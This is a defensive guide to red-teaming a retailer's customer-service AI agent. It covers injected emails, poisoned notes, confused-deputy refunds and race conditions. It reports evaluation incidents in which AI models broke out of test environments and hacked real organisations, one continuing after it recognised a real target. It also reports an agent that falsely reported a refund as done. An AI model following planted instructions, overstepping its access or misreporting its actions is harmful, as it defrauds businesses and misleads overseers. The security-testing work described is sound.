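Someone must be able to switch the agent off during the test. The rules should list names and telephone numbers for this person and a deputy, one of whom should be on duty whenever the testers are working in production. The switch should make the harness refuse all tool calls or revoke the agent's credentials. Telling the model to stop is not enough, because that only adds more text to its input. The person responsible should try the switch before the test begins and time how long it takes. Customers will keep writing while the agent is off, so staff need to be ready to answer them.

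Each tester should have a separate mailbox and login, and each attack should have a reference number that the harness copies into its record of every tool call. If a suspicious refund appears during the test, the retailer can then tell whether a tester caused it. Without these records, staff might mistake a real fraudster's attempts for part of the test. The testers should also keep their own log of the time and content of everything they send, in case an attacker can alter the agent's log.

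### Real personal data and cleaning up

Even a careful test may turn up a real customer's data, for example if an order lookup returns the wrong record or a stored note mentions another person. The tester should stop there and not open more records to see how many are exposed. The tester should record what kind of data appeared, when, and by which route, with names and addresses blacked out. Under Devansh's model rules, testers may not take user data away unless the client has explicitly authorised it for a demonstration, and they must destroy all test data after the engagement.

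The testers should tell the retailer the same day, because the retailer may have a legal duty to notify a regulator or the customer. Its privacy lawyers should decide whether to notify them. The Commission's rules for financial firms list "potential breach notification" among the tasks at the end of a test. The data may also have reached the model provider, whose systems processed the text, so the retailer should find out how long the provider keeps it.

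Cleaning up after an agent test involves more than deleting test accounts. Testers plant hostile text in emails, attachments and delivery instructions, and the agent may save its own notes about what it reads. If one of those notes stays in memory, the test has introduced the kind of weakness it was meant to find. Testers should therefore keep a register of everything they plant and everything they see the agent store, and clear each item at the end. The register should also include refunds pending in the approval queue, because a clerk might approve one a week later.

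They should first save the evidence somewhere the agent can't read it, since they will need the same texts for the retest. Then they should delete the items. A good way to check that none remain is to start a new session as each test customer and search the model's input for the marks. If a mark appears, a copy has survived, perhaps in a search index or a cache. Backups are harder to clean. The Commission's rules call for procedures for restoring backups that may contain tools or malware from the test, and planted notes need the same treatment. The retailer could keep the register with its recovery instructions, so that whoever restores last month's database knows which notes to delete again.

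### Checking that the copy is sealed

Attacking a staging copy is safe only if nothing in the copy can reach the outside world. In 2026, several AI companies found that test environments they believed were sealed had been connected to the internet. The tests measured how well AI models could hack by having them try to break into fictional companies. None involved a business agent that serves customers, but they show that such an error can go unnoticed.

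The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models got onto the internet and broke into the systems of real organisations, three in total. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing firm that supplied the environment. The models mostly believed that what they found was part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, one gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

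Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that its engineers had invented a company name that turned out to match a real domain. They normally check for such clashes, but missed this one. Other customers of the firm had similar incidents. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Meta confirmed Irregular's involvement in one, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's models, too, had compromised outside organisations. Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, confirmed in a statement in The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) that the Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during an evaluation, which took place in May. She said that it stopped in every case. Google also says that Irregular has since changed its testing processes, according to Eastern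 Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

These cases are weak evidence of how often containment fails elsewhere. Irregular attributes its customers' disclosures to the same underlying issue, so they are closer to one mistake found several times than to independent failures. The total number of incidents is also unclear. Security experts quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* complained that the firm's account left key questions unanswered.

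Occasional spot checks are a poor safeguard against incidents this rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. Testing the internet connection is much easier. Anthropic says that measures such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests could have prevented the incidents.

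Before the first attack, one of the retailer's engineers should try to reach the live payment system, the live order database, an outside mailbox and a public website from inside the copy, using the copy's own credentials. Every attempt should fail. The copy needs to connect to the model provider and the payment sandbox, so the engineers should list the connections it is allowed and block all others. They should repeat the check each morning and after any configuration change.

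A check like this would not have stopped OpenAI's models from escaping an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw, the incident that prompted Anthropic's review. The retailer should therefore also have an alarm that goes off when the copy attempts any connection that isn't on the list.

Invented test data also needs checking, because a made-up customer's email address may belong to a real person, who would then receive whatever the agent sends. The retailer can avoid this by using only email domains it owns. Irregular now recommends rechecking fictional names before every run, because people keep registering new domains.

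If testers use AI tools to generate or send attacks, the tools' instructions need to state the scope, and the network should block everything outside it. One of Anthropic's models continued an attack after identifying that it had reached a real company's systems.

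## Testing what text from outside can make the agent do

The retailer's plan has ten pairs of input and outcome. For each pair, the testers follow the same steps, playing an outsider who can put text in front of the agent through that input and wants that outcome.

1. Confirm that the agent behaves normally, by sending ordinary emails that need the same tools as the attack.
2. Pick one forbidden outcome and write down which record, in which system, would prove that it happened.
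3. Place the test instructions where an outsider could place them, with no more access than an outsider has.
4. Let the text reach the model by the ordinary route, through the mail filter and the rest of the harness.
5. Check the chosen record, whatever the agent wrote in its reply.
6. Restore the starting state and repeat the run several times. Then change the attack in light of the results and try again.

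One reason to include ordinary emails in the test is to find out whether a filter is so strict that it makes the agent useless. Injection attacks alone can't show this, because an agent that ignored all its email would pass. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences against injection, includes a detector that stopped every attack on one set of test questions. With that detector, the system scored zero for useful answers even when nobody was attacking it, compared with 0.28 with no defence.

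Testers who paste an instruction straight into the delivery-instructions field in the database could end up testing an attack that no customer could carry out. For example, the checkout page might cut that field off at 100 characters. Where real emails are too slow for hundreds of runs, OWASP AI Exchange suggests a dedicated testing interface that sends the text along the same route as untrusted data, including any filters.

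Testers can easily forget to restore the starting state between runs. After a successful run, the order is already refunded and the agent may have stored a note about it, so a second run from that state doesn't repeat the first.

Checking a record also avoids arguments over what counts as success. Many studies use a second language model to judge this, and the choice of judge changes the result. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, a model judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while a heuristic check counted 15.4%. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), which covers 14,560 automated runs against one agent harness, also used two judges. Their counts were similar for completed attacks (819 and 772) but far apart for partial compliance (298 and 1,060). Testers can confirm a refund in the payment system without a judge. They should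 still note how far each failed attempt got, because an attempt that reached the model and nearly worked is the best starting point for the next one.

### Emails, threads, records and notes

The test that takes the least effort is a single email. The testers start with known types of attack, such as text that claims authority or imitates the system's own formatting, and adapt them to the retailer's refund policy and vocabulary. They then vary the wording, layout and encoding, because a filter that recognises one version may miss another.

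Long email threads need separate test runs. Testers can't fully script these in advance, because the agent's replies will differ from run to run and the tester has to respond to them. Testers should also find out how the harness handles the thread's history. If it passes quoted text from earlier emails to the model, an attacker can invent a quotation in which the agent has already agreed to something.

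A test that relies on retrieved text can fail because the text never reached the model. OWASP AI Exchange therefore advises testers to put the document in through the real pipeline and confirm that the agent retrieves it before testing whether the model acts on it. They should try documents that rank low for a query as well as the one that ranks first. For the retailer's agent, testers can do the equivalent by entering delivery instructions at the checkout page, triggering an order lookup, and confirming that the text appears in the model's input. Attachments need the same check, because the software that extracts their text may drop some of it.

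Testing stored notes takes at least two sessions. In the first, the testers send an email designed to influence the agent's stored note about the customer. They inspect the note, end the session, and later send an innocent email from the same customer. They record separately whether the hostile text got into the note, whether the note was later included in the model's input, and whether the agent then did anything forbidden. If they checked only for forbidden actions, they could miss a poisoned note that happened to have no effect during the test.

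*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) describes similar delayed attacks hidden in "skills", packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. The attack writes something to a stored file, and that content causes harm in a later session. The whole chain succeeded in 44.2% to 79.4% of cases, depending on the kind of harm. An agent is probably more likely to follow instructions in an installed skill than in a customer's email, so the success rates for attacks through the retailer's notes may well be lower.

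### One attack, from email to refund

One pair to test is "email text" and "refunds someone else's order". The testers work in the staging copy, connected to the payment sandbox. One test customer, the attacker, has bought a kettle for $60, and another, the victim, has bought a toaster for $90. The attack succeeds if the toaster order is refunded in the sandbox. All the figures and results in this example are invented.

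First, the attacker writes about a cracked kettle and receives the correct $60 refund. She then openly asks for a refund on the toaster, quoting the victim's order number. The harness blocks the lookup because the order belongs to another account, and the agent declines the request. Both results match the retailer's description of normal behaviour.

The first attack adds a paragraph to the kettle complaint, disguised as a note from the retailer's returns department, that requests the toaster refund as well. The agent issued no toaster refund in 20 runs, but the logs show that in most of them the model tried to look up the toaster order and stopped only when the harness blocked the lookup.

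So the tester writes a second version that makes the lookup unnecessary and presents the toaster refund as something the agent must finish before it can deal with the kettle. Posing the malicious task as a prerequisite for the real one is a common technique, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

In 20 runs of the second version, the model requests the toaster refund six times. Each request is for $90, which is under the $200 limit, so the harness passes all six to the sandbox, which records them. In four of the six, the agent's reply mentions only the kettle. In one of the other 14 runs, the agent claims that both refunds went through, although the sandbox shows no toaster refund. A tester who read only the replies would have counted three successes, one of them false.

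The tester then sends the same email 20 times without the hostile paragraph and gets no toaster refunds. This makes it much more likely that the paragraph was the cause. Removing only the reference to the returns department makes little difference, so a filter that looks for false claims of authority would probably not have helped.

The refund goes back to the victim's card, so a stranger gains nothing from it. But a fraudster who holds both accounts gets a free toaster, and the retailer loses $90 in either case. The harness checked who owned the order for a lookup but not for a refund. The testers investigate why in the API tests, which cover access checks in code.

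### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

The second email worked because somebody read the logs and changed the first one. Several studies have measured how much difference such changes make.

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an early test of this kind, the AgentDojo experiment, in January 2025. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks using some of the tasks in the simulated office, then tried them on tasks they had held back. NIST reports that the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks, though designed for the office, also worked in the other three simulated settings.

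CAISI then tested the effect of repeating attacks, using five malicious tasks that ranged from sending a harmless email to emailing out the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt per task to 80% with 25. Rates differed widely between tasks, and CAISI points out that a low rate on the theft of a user's files may deserve more attention than a high rate on the harmless email.

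That model is now two years old, so 81% shouldn't be taken as the risk from a current one. The gap between old and new attacks has held up better. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. Most of the defences had success rates near zero in their original tests, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One of the defences repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model is less likely to lose track of it. Fixed attacks beat defences of this type as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that kept revising its attack beat this one more than 95% of the time.

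Unlike a fraudster writing to the retailer, these attackers had plenty of computing power and, when they attacked detectors, could see each detector's confidence score. Their results are best read as a worst case for the defences. Even so, a supplier who quotes a 1% success rate should be able to say whether the attackers were allowed to adapt, and for how long.

### Two public competitions

Competitions let many people adapt their attacks at once. Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 made an agent break its rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that every model failed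 on every type of forbidden behaviour.

The most useful result for the retailer is that attacks hidden in data the agent read (indirect injection) succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed to the agent (direct injection). For forbidden actions, as opposed to forbidden words or disclosures, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose their own methods, so this wasn't a controlled comparison, but it is a good reason not to spend all the testing time on the text of the emails.

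Published success rates can be calculated in different ways, so it helps to check what each was divided by before comparing them. Sixty thousand successes in 1.8 million attempts is a little over 3%, but the paper's overall average is 12.7%, which must reflect a different way of averaging or counting. Gray Swan gives a range of 1.47% to 6.49% for individual models.

Gray Swan's second large competition, reported in March 2026, covered only indirect injection and made success harder by requiring the agent to hide the harmful action from the user as well as carry it out. The company's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts over three weeks against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5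 Pro.

The models, the scenarios and the definition of success all changed from one year to the next, so the fall from 27.1% to 8.5% doesn't mean that agents became three times safer.

In any test, it is useful to record whether a successful attack went unnoticed. In the competition, the agent hid the attack from the person it was working for. With the retailer's agent, the person reading the reply is often the attacker, and the retailer's staff and the real account holder are the ones who don't know about the attack. For every successful attack, the testers should therefore note whether anything would have alerted the staff or the account holder, such as a confirmation email to the account holder or an entry in a report that someone reads.

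The 0.5% rate applies only to attempts by attackers, and most of the retailer's emails come from ordinary customers. Dziemian therefore somewhat overstates the risk when he argues that even 0.5% is serious because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. He also observes, more worryingly, that participants kept breaking the models at a roughly constant rate until the end, with no sign that they were running out of ideas.

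In the competition, attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had broken weak models rarely worked on strong ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports the same pattern. This suggests that a testing firm should keep attacks that have beaten a strong model and try them before its other old attacks.

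### Where the rates stand in late 2026

Known attacks now fail much more often against the best models. In July 2026 Anthropic published a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, for Claude Opus 5. On the benchmark it used, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The rate for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, was 16.5%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose from 3.1% with one attempt to 20.0% with 15. Anthropic has an interest in ranking its own model first, but the difference between one attempt and 15 is informative regardless of who publishes it.

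Gray Swan planned further rounds every quarter. By the autumn, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from its arena worked on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team built a stronger attacker to find out whether this meant the problem was solved.

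The researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent is finishing an ordinary task, such as booking a tutoring session, when it reads a planted instruction to use an unrelated tool. Most of the planted instructions were harmless in themselves, because the researchers wanted to measure only whether the agent would follow instructions from an outsider. A model may refuse an outsider's instruction to steal a password because it involves theft, but still follow a harmless one. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams. They shared notes, saw one another's best attempts, and received a score after each attempt for how close they had come to succeeding. Together they had at most 320 attempts per scenario.

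Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model in the study, succeeded within 150 attempts in 13 of the 100 scenarios, and within the full budget in 34. Attacks on three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, succeeded in 99. Google had switched off the defences that normally protect its own models, so these results are for the models alone, and a finished product would presumably resist more attacks. The attackers also got far more feedback than a customer who gets one reply to each email.

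The attack success rate for a leading model may therefore be about 2% or about 34%, depending on who is attacking, how often they may try and what they are told after each failure. The retailer, whose mailbox is open to anyone all day, can probably limit the number of attempts more easily than the other two factors, for example by sending a customer's thread to a person after several refused requests.

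### People and automated attackers

It is unclear whether the retailer still needs human testers if 16 software agents can do this. A year ago the evidence favoured people. On a selected set of scenarios, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time and their human participants 100%, often with less feedback from the target. But the 100% is the collective score of over 500 participants, so it doesn't show that the two or three people a retailer can afford would beat a good tool.

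Tools have always been able to test more cases than people can. Nobody would pay people to carry out the 14,560 runs in the DeepSeek Harness assessment, 68.4% of which ended in an explicit refusal. Tools can also keep attacking for longer. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds against three commercial models with their built-in safeguards on. It extracted all three planted secrets from every model, taking no more than ten rounds for two of them.

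According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, a December 2025 study with Stanford found that purpose-built AI agents can outperform most human professionals in real-world penetration testing at a fraction of the cost. The finding may be right even though Gray Swan sells automated testing. But the study took place in a live enterprise, so it is better evidence about breaking into a company's systems than about persuading a retail agent to give a refund.

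Kurakin and colleagues write that human red teaming "may be nearing saturation", meaning that people have almost stopped finding attacks that work on the best models. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the figure of under 1% comes from replaying attacks that people had written earlier, in many cases against other models. Nasr and colleagues warned against trusting low scores on fixed sets of attacks like this one. The Google team did not report a fairer comparison, which would give skilled people the same new model, the same feedback and a similar budget.

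The results show that automated attackers differ greatly in how often they succeed. The weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded against Argon in almost none of the scenarios within 150 attempts, while Argon succeeded in 13 when it attacked itself. A retailer that buys an automated test should ask which model does the attacking, because a weak attacker may find nothing even when the agent is vulnerable.

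Good tools are probably now as good as most human testers at searching through wordings. The rest of the job is harder to automate, because somebody has to define the score that an automated attacker tries to raise. If the score counts only refunds against the toaster order, the tool will miss a run in which the agent promised the attacker a free replacement. Someone also had to realise that a refund to the victim's card can still be fraud.

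During the retailer's ten days, testers could sensibly start by exploring each pair themselves until they understand how the agent fails. A tool can then run variations in the staging copy overnight. In the morning, the testers read the successful attacks and near misses, and check each success against the payment records. They should also read a sample of the failed attacks, because a scoring error can mark a successful attack as a failure and make the agent look well defended.

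### Why a model's rate doesn't describe one company's agent

Published results for individual models give little support for assuming that, if the developer's system card reports a 2% rate for the retailer's model, the agent's rate will also be about 2%.

On the benchmark that Schneier on Security quotes, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 5.9% of the time. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports an average success rate of 10.7% against the same model when the hostile text was in documents it used to produce compliance paperwork. The rate was 0% for attempts to override the model's instructions and 5% for attempts to make it leave something out, so at least one other type of attack must have succeeded considerably more often than the average.

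The gap is wider for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its attack success rate in the 2026 competition was 1.0%. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) reported a rate of 11.1% with no added defences, using attacks that tamper with the agent's existing task instead of giving it a new one. The two studies counted success differently, and the competition required concealment, so the rates are only loosely comparable. Still, the competition result alone would have given a buyer no reason to expect the higher rate.

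Whether an attack succeeds depends on the system around the model as well as the model itself. *ACEA* (2026), which tests attacking systems against defending ones, found that with the same attacker and defence, no attacks succeeded against one target and 70% succeeded against another, because the targets ran on different models. In other comparisons, weakening the software framework around the defending model changed the results when weakening the model alone had not.

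The developer's benchmark also leaves out the retailer's own tools, limits and records, so it can overstate or understate how easily the retailer's agent can be fooled. A good mail filter might stop attacks that would have fooled the model alone, while a badly worded system prompt that tells the agent to resolve every complaint in one reply might make it easier to fool.

The published rate is still useful for choosing between models, particularly when the same people tested both in the same way. But the design of the agent can matter more than the choice of model. For example, two shops might use the same model and receive the toaster email. In one, the model supplies the order number for a refund, and the attack works six times in 20. In the other, the harness offers the model only the orders on the matched account, so the model can't request the toaster refund even though it may be fooled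 just as easily.

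## Testing the permissions, tools and APIs behind the agent

The toaster email worked because the model requested a refund and the harness passed the request on. During the three days of direct API tests, the testers assume that an attacker has already misled the model and can make it call any tool with any values. They then check which of these calls the remaining controls stop.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases that agents make on people's behalf, is based on the same assumption. According to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), AP2's security document calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and tells designers to treat every agent as a potential attacker.

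The assumption also saves time. A model may respond differently to the same email, but code that compares an order's owner with the person asking should return the same result every time. One or two direct calls can often settle a question that would take 20 emails to test through the model.

### The confused deputy

In the toaster attack, the agent was a confused deputy, meaning it used its own broad rights on behalf of someone with narrow ones. The attacker is allowed to see and change only her own orders, but the agent's credentials cover everyone's. She can reach another customer's order without stealing those credentials by getting the agent to use them for her.

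With the shared service account that the invented retailer uses, this is what happens.

1. The harness matches the attacker's email to her account.
2. The model requests a $90 refund on the victim's toaster.
3. The harness sends the request with the retailer's payment key.
4. The payment system checks the key, which is valid. Nothing in the request identifies the customer who asked, so it pays.

The same trick failed on the order lookup only because a programmer had written an ownership check into that tool. The testers read the code and find that the programmer expected every refund to follow a successful lookup, so nobody repeated the check in the refund tool. The address-change tool lacks it too. (These results are invented, like all the others for this agent.) With a shared account, programmers have to remember to add the check to each new tool.

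The alternative is a credential tied to the customer. After matching the email, the harness obtains a token that names the attacker's account and expires within minutes. The refund service accepts only such tokens and compares the account in the token with the owner of the order. It would reject the toaster refund at step 4 even though the harness had skipped that check. A payment processor may have no record of the retailer's customers, so the retailer would then need its own small service to hold the payment key and make the comparison.

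Credentials tied to a user need testing as well. If the model supplies the account name when the harness requests a token, an attacker can trick it into supplying the victim's. If the mail system accepts a forged sender address, the harness will obtain a genuine token for the wrong person. The program that issues the tokens can issue one for anybody, so it can also become a confused deputy, tricked into misusing its authority. Still, examining one issuer closely is easier than confirming that every tool has the right permission check in its code.

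Tenable, a security firm, described a confused deputy vulnerability in Dialogflow, Google's platform for building customer-service agents. Some of the agents' tools ran under the platform's own service identity, which had broad permissions across Google's cloud. Someone with permission to edit an agent's tools could therefore make the agent call cloud services that they weren't allowed to use themselves.

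### Calling the gateway without the model

The testers write a short program that sends tool calls straight to the API gateway.

1. They ask the agent for something ordinary and copy the resulting tool call from the log.
2. They send an identical call from their own program, using the attacker's session. It should work. If it doesn't, their setup is wrong and later refusals will prove nothing.
3. They change one value, such as the order number, after writing down what the gateway ought to do.
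4. They check the record in the database or payment system.
5. They try again with an expired credential and with none at all.

A model's refusals can hide a missing permission check. Suppose the testers ask the agent 20 times to redirect the victim's parcel, and it declines every time. They then send the address change directly to the API, and it goes through. The refusals are useful information about the model, but a new model version or a better-written email could change that result. Direct calls also let testers try values that a model would rarely produce by itself, such as a refund of minus $50.

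*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM researchers ran on proprietary products in 2025. One product was a platform on which users build chatbots and write their own tools. Its debugging screen let users bypass the model and run any custom tool with any arguments, so the model's filters and safety training couldn't intervene. When the researchers instead asked the model for code that would give them remote control of the machine, it identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway.

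Codewall, a security start-up, claims that its autonomous agent took over company accounts at Jack & Jill, a recruiting platform, within an hour by combining four flaws, including a missing role check. It says the agent also talked to the platform's voice bot for 28 rounds and the bot's guardrails held, although the bot addressed a fake Donald Trump as "Mr. President". The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter* notes that Codewall is the only source for these claims. If they are accurate, a buyer who tested only the conversation would have received a fairly good report despite the four flaws.

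Direct calls can overstate the risk. They show that a control is missing, but not that an outsider could exploit the gap, because outsiders can't normally send calls to the gateway. Testers should therefore try to reach each gap by email and report whether they succeeded. They also can't rely on an automated tool alone. Even AWS advises customers to add scenarios by hand for manipulated tool parameters and for injection that passes from one agent to another.

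### Separating one customer's data from another's

On the first API day, the testers use the attacker's session to request the victim's data from each tool. They try every identifier a tool accepts, including the order number, email address and postcode.

Some systems accept knowledge of an identifier as proof of identity. Tenable found this flaw in Chat AI, a Yuma AI chatbot used by several online shops. Without logging in, anyone could obtain a customer's purchases and shipping address by supplying that customer's email address or an order number. Friends, former partners and anyone who finds a discarded parcel may know those details. Tenable's advisory is brief and lists no known solution, but it describes the flaw well enough to design a test. The tester can send the agent the victim's correct details from the attacker's mailbox and check what it returns.

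Refusals can leak information too. If the lookup tool returns "this order belongs to another customer" for some numbers and "no such order" for others, an attacker can find out which orders exist. A tool that blocks access to an order might still include it in a list of all parcels going to a postcode. The testers should try lists, counts and error messages as well as single records.

#### The search index

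Many agents search an index of documents instead of, or as well as, a database. Suppose the retailer adds an index of old customer emails so that the agent can see how staff settled similar complaints. The indexing software copies each email, splits it into pieces and stores them so that similar text is easy to find. The mail system holds the rules about who may read each email, and unless the software copies those rules too, every piece is available to every search.

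OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to query the index directly with different users' credentials and compare the results with the permissions at the source. For the retailer, the testers put a marked email in the victim's account, then use the attacker's credentials to search for its exact wording. They repeat the search with vaguer wording, because a similarity search may return text that shares no words with the query. As with the order lookup, any result from the victim's account is a finding, whatever the model does with it.

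They should also check who can write to the index. Rapid7 lists a vulnerability in Deloitte's AI Assist for Customer, whose interfaces let an attacker who knew some additional parameters read or add to the assistant's document collection without logging in. The service began requiring authentication on 25 March 2026. At the retailer, someone with such access could plant hostile text without sending an email, so the mail filter would not inspect it. A planted document may also carry a false author or date. OWASP AI Exchange suggests forging these fields to see whether the system trusts a document more when it appears to come from head office.

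The index also needs protection as stored data. It holds lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each piece of text, and someone with a stolen copy may be able to reconstruct some of the wording from them. OWASP AI Exchange recommends attempting this reconstruction. Until the testers have tried it, the retailer should probably treat a leaked backup of the index like a leaked mailbox.

#### Deleted and corrected records

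To test deletion, the testers create a marked record, confirm that the agent can find it, and delete it at the source. They search again immediately, an hour later and the next day, each time in a new session. An hour's delay may be acceptable if the retailer knew about it, but a record that still appears the next day is probably in a cache or an index that the deletion didn't reach.

The testers should test corrections in the same way. If a customer moves house and the agent's notes keep the old address, the agent could send a parcel there even without an attacker. The testers should also check temporary storage. Eykholt and colleagues found that files on the chatbot platform persisted between runs, which could let one user read files left by an earlier user's agent.

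### Refunds, limits and repeated requests

The second day is for payments, and the testers work in the sandbox. All the results here are invented.

| Direct request to the refund tool | Correct outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $240 on a $300 order | Waits for approval | Waits |
| $200 on a $60 order | Refused | Refused |
| $150 twice on a $300 order, one minute apart | Second request waits | Both paid |
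| $150 twice on a $180 order, one minute apart | Second request refused | Refused |
| $150 twice on a $180 order, at the same moment | Second request refused | Both paid in 3 of 20 attempts |
| $60 to a card that didn't pay for the order | Refused | Refused |

The first result shows that the limit works when a request passes through the harness. The testers also send the sandbox a $240 payment request using only the payment key, without the harness, and the sandbox pays. The $200 limit therefore wouldn't apply to an attacker who obtained the key. Ideally, the payment system or a service in front of it would enforce the limit for requests from any program. The testers should also try the limit with another currency, since 200 pounds is worth more than 200 dollars.

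In the third test, the harness compares each refund with $200 but keeps no running total, so an attacker can get $300 without approval. This is one of the retailer's four forbidden outcomes. Keeping a total for each order would prevent this. An attacker could still spread refunds over many orders, so the retailer may also want a daily total for each customer.

The fourth and fifth tests send the same two requests with different timing. The payment system does keep a total of refunds, to avoid refunding more than the customer paid. When the requests are a minute apart, only $30 remains after the first, so the system refuses the second. When they arrive together, the system sometimes checks both before recording either, finds $180 available each time, and pays $300 on a $180 order. This is called a race condition. Because it depends on timing, a single attempt proves little, and timing in a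 sandbox may differ from timing in the live system.

Duplicate payments can happen without an attacker. If the payment system makes a refund but its reply gets lost, the harness may treat the request as failed and retry it. The usual protection is to give each request a unique reference, which the retry reuses, so that the payment system can detect the repeat and avoid paying twice. The testers can check this by blocking the reply in the staging copy and counting the refunds. They should then test a harder case, in which a long thread leads the model to request a refund for the kettle after it has already made one. The second request has a new reference, so this protection won't stop it.

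To check whether the agent can change a payment's recipient, the testers read the payment system's documentation as well as the tool description that the model receives. The description might mention only an order number and an amount, while the payment system also accepts an optional destination field. If the gateway passes on fields it doesn't recognise, a misled model can use that field to change the recipient. The harness should reject any field that the tool doesn't need.

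### What the approver sees and what the system executes

Large refunds need a clerk's approval, and the testers check whether the refund she approves is the one the system will issue. They compare the approval screen with the stored request field by field. They then change the amount after the clerk has opened the request but before she approves it. If the queue stores only a reference to a request that the agent can still edit, she may read $240 and approve $2,400. The approval should be valid only for the order, amount and recipient she saw, and only once, which the testers check by submitting it twice.

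Approvers may also see less text than the model does. The other product that Eykholt and colleagues tested was an assistant that repaired bugs reported on GitHub. A developer started it by tagging a bug report. The researchers hid instructions in the report's formatting, so the developer saw an ordinary report while the assistant also read the instructions. The product's team had argued that users who tagged a report were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", but the researchers reasonably concluded that this kind of approval is not a reliable boundary. To check for the same problem, the retailer's testers can compare the raw text of a customer's email with what appears on the clerk's screen.

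They should also check whether the screen displays text as plain text or interprets it as web page code. In the second case, text that the model copies from an email could run as code in the clerk's browser. Quarkslab, a security company, demonstrated an attack on a customer's production assistant that combined unchecked model output with ordinary web flaws. It published the details using a mock medical assistant to protect the customer's identity.

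#### Signed payments

AP2 is meant to make approvals trustworthy by storing the user's authorisation in cryptographically signed records called mandates. Mandates can include constraints, which the protocol checks before a purchase goes through. In theory, even a completely misled agent can spend only within those constraints.

Researchers have started to test this. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) reports prompt injection attacks on an AP2 system built for the study. In that system, the user confirms a shopping cart, and separate agents handle shopping, selling, payment processing and the user's credentials. The paper mainly argues that the signatures protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning behind it. For example, a signature can prove that nobody altered an order for a $400 blender, even if the agent chose that blender because of a hostile product description. *Beyond the Mandate*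 (2026) identifies the same gap in catalogue data, tool results and messages between agents, all of which shape a mandate before anyone signs it. It also presents a scanner for such weaknesses, which the researchers tried on their own testbed.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* found that AP2's software supports constraints, but the sample agent for purchases that a user confirms creates its mandates without any. A company that built on the sample without adding constraints would have mandates with valid signatures but no limits. The agent also looks up payment methods before there is a cart, so no mandate can restrict that step. The security document covers the theft of a payment credential from a merchant, but not the disclosure of another person's payment details to the agent.

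These studies examined a protocol, its sample code and test systems, so they don't show how many real shops have the problem. In this version of the protocol, the user still confirms the cart, and a careful user might notice the blender. A company that uses AP2 can test for the problem with little effort by opening some real mandates, checking whether they contain constraints, and attempting a purchase that violates them.

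### Write rights, keys, logs and other agents

On the third day, the testers test the production APIs, using the copy when a change could affect customers. They first compare what each credential allows with how the agent has used it over the past month. Permissions the agent never used are candidates for removal. The testers try each of these, because a permission's name does not always show what it allows.

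Testers look for keys anywhere the model or an outsider might read them, including the model's input, stored notes, logs and tools' error messages. One easy method is to make every tool fail, for example by sending it a date as an order number, and read what it returns. Eykholt and colleagues found security certificates and the addresses of internal services on the machine that ran the chatbot platform's tools. It could also connect freely to the internet, so an attacker who gained access to it could send data out. The retailer's testers should try connecting to an outside server from where their agent's tools run, and check that a revoked key stops working.

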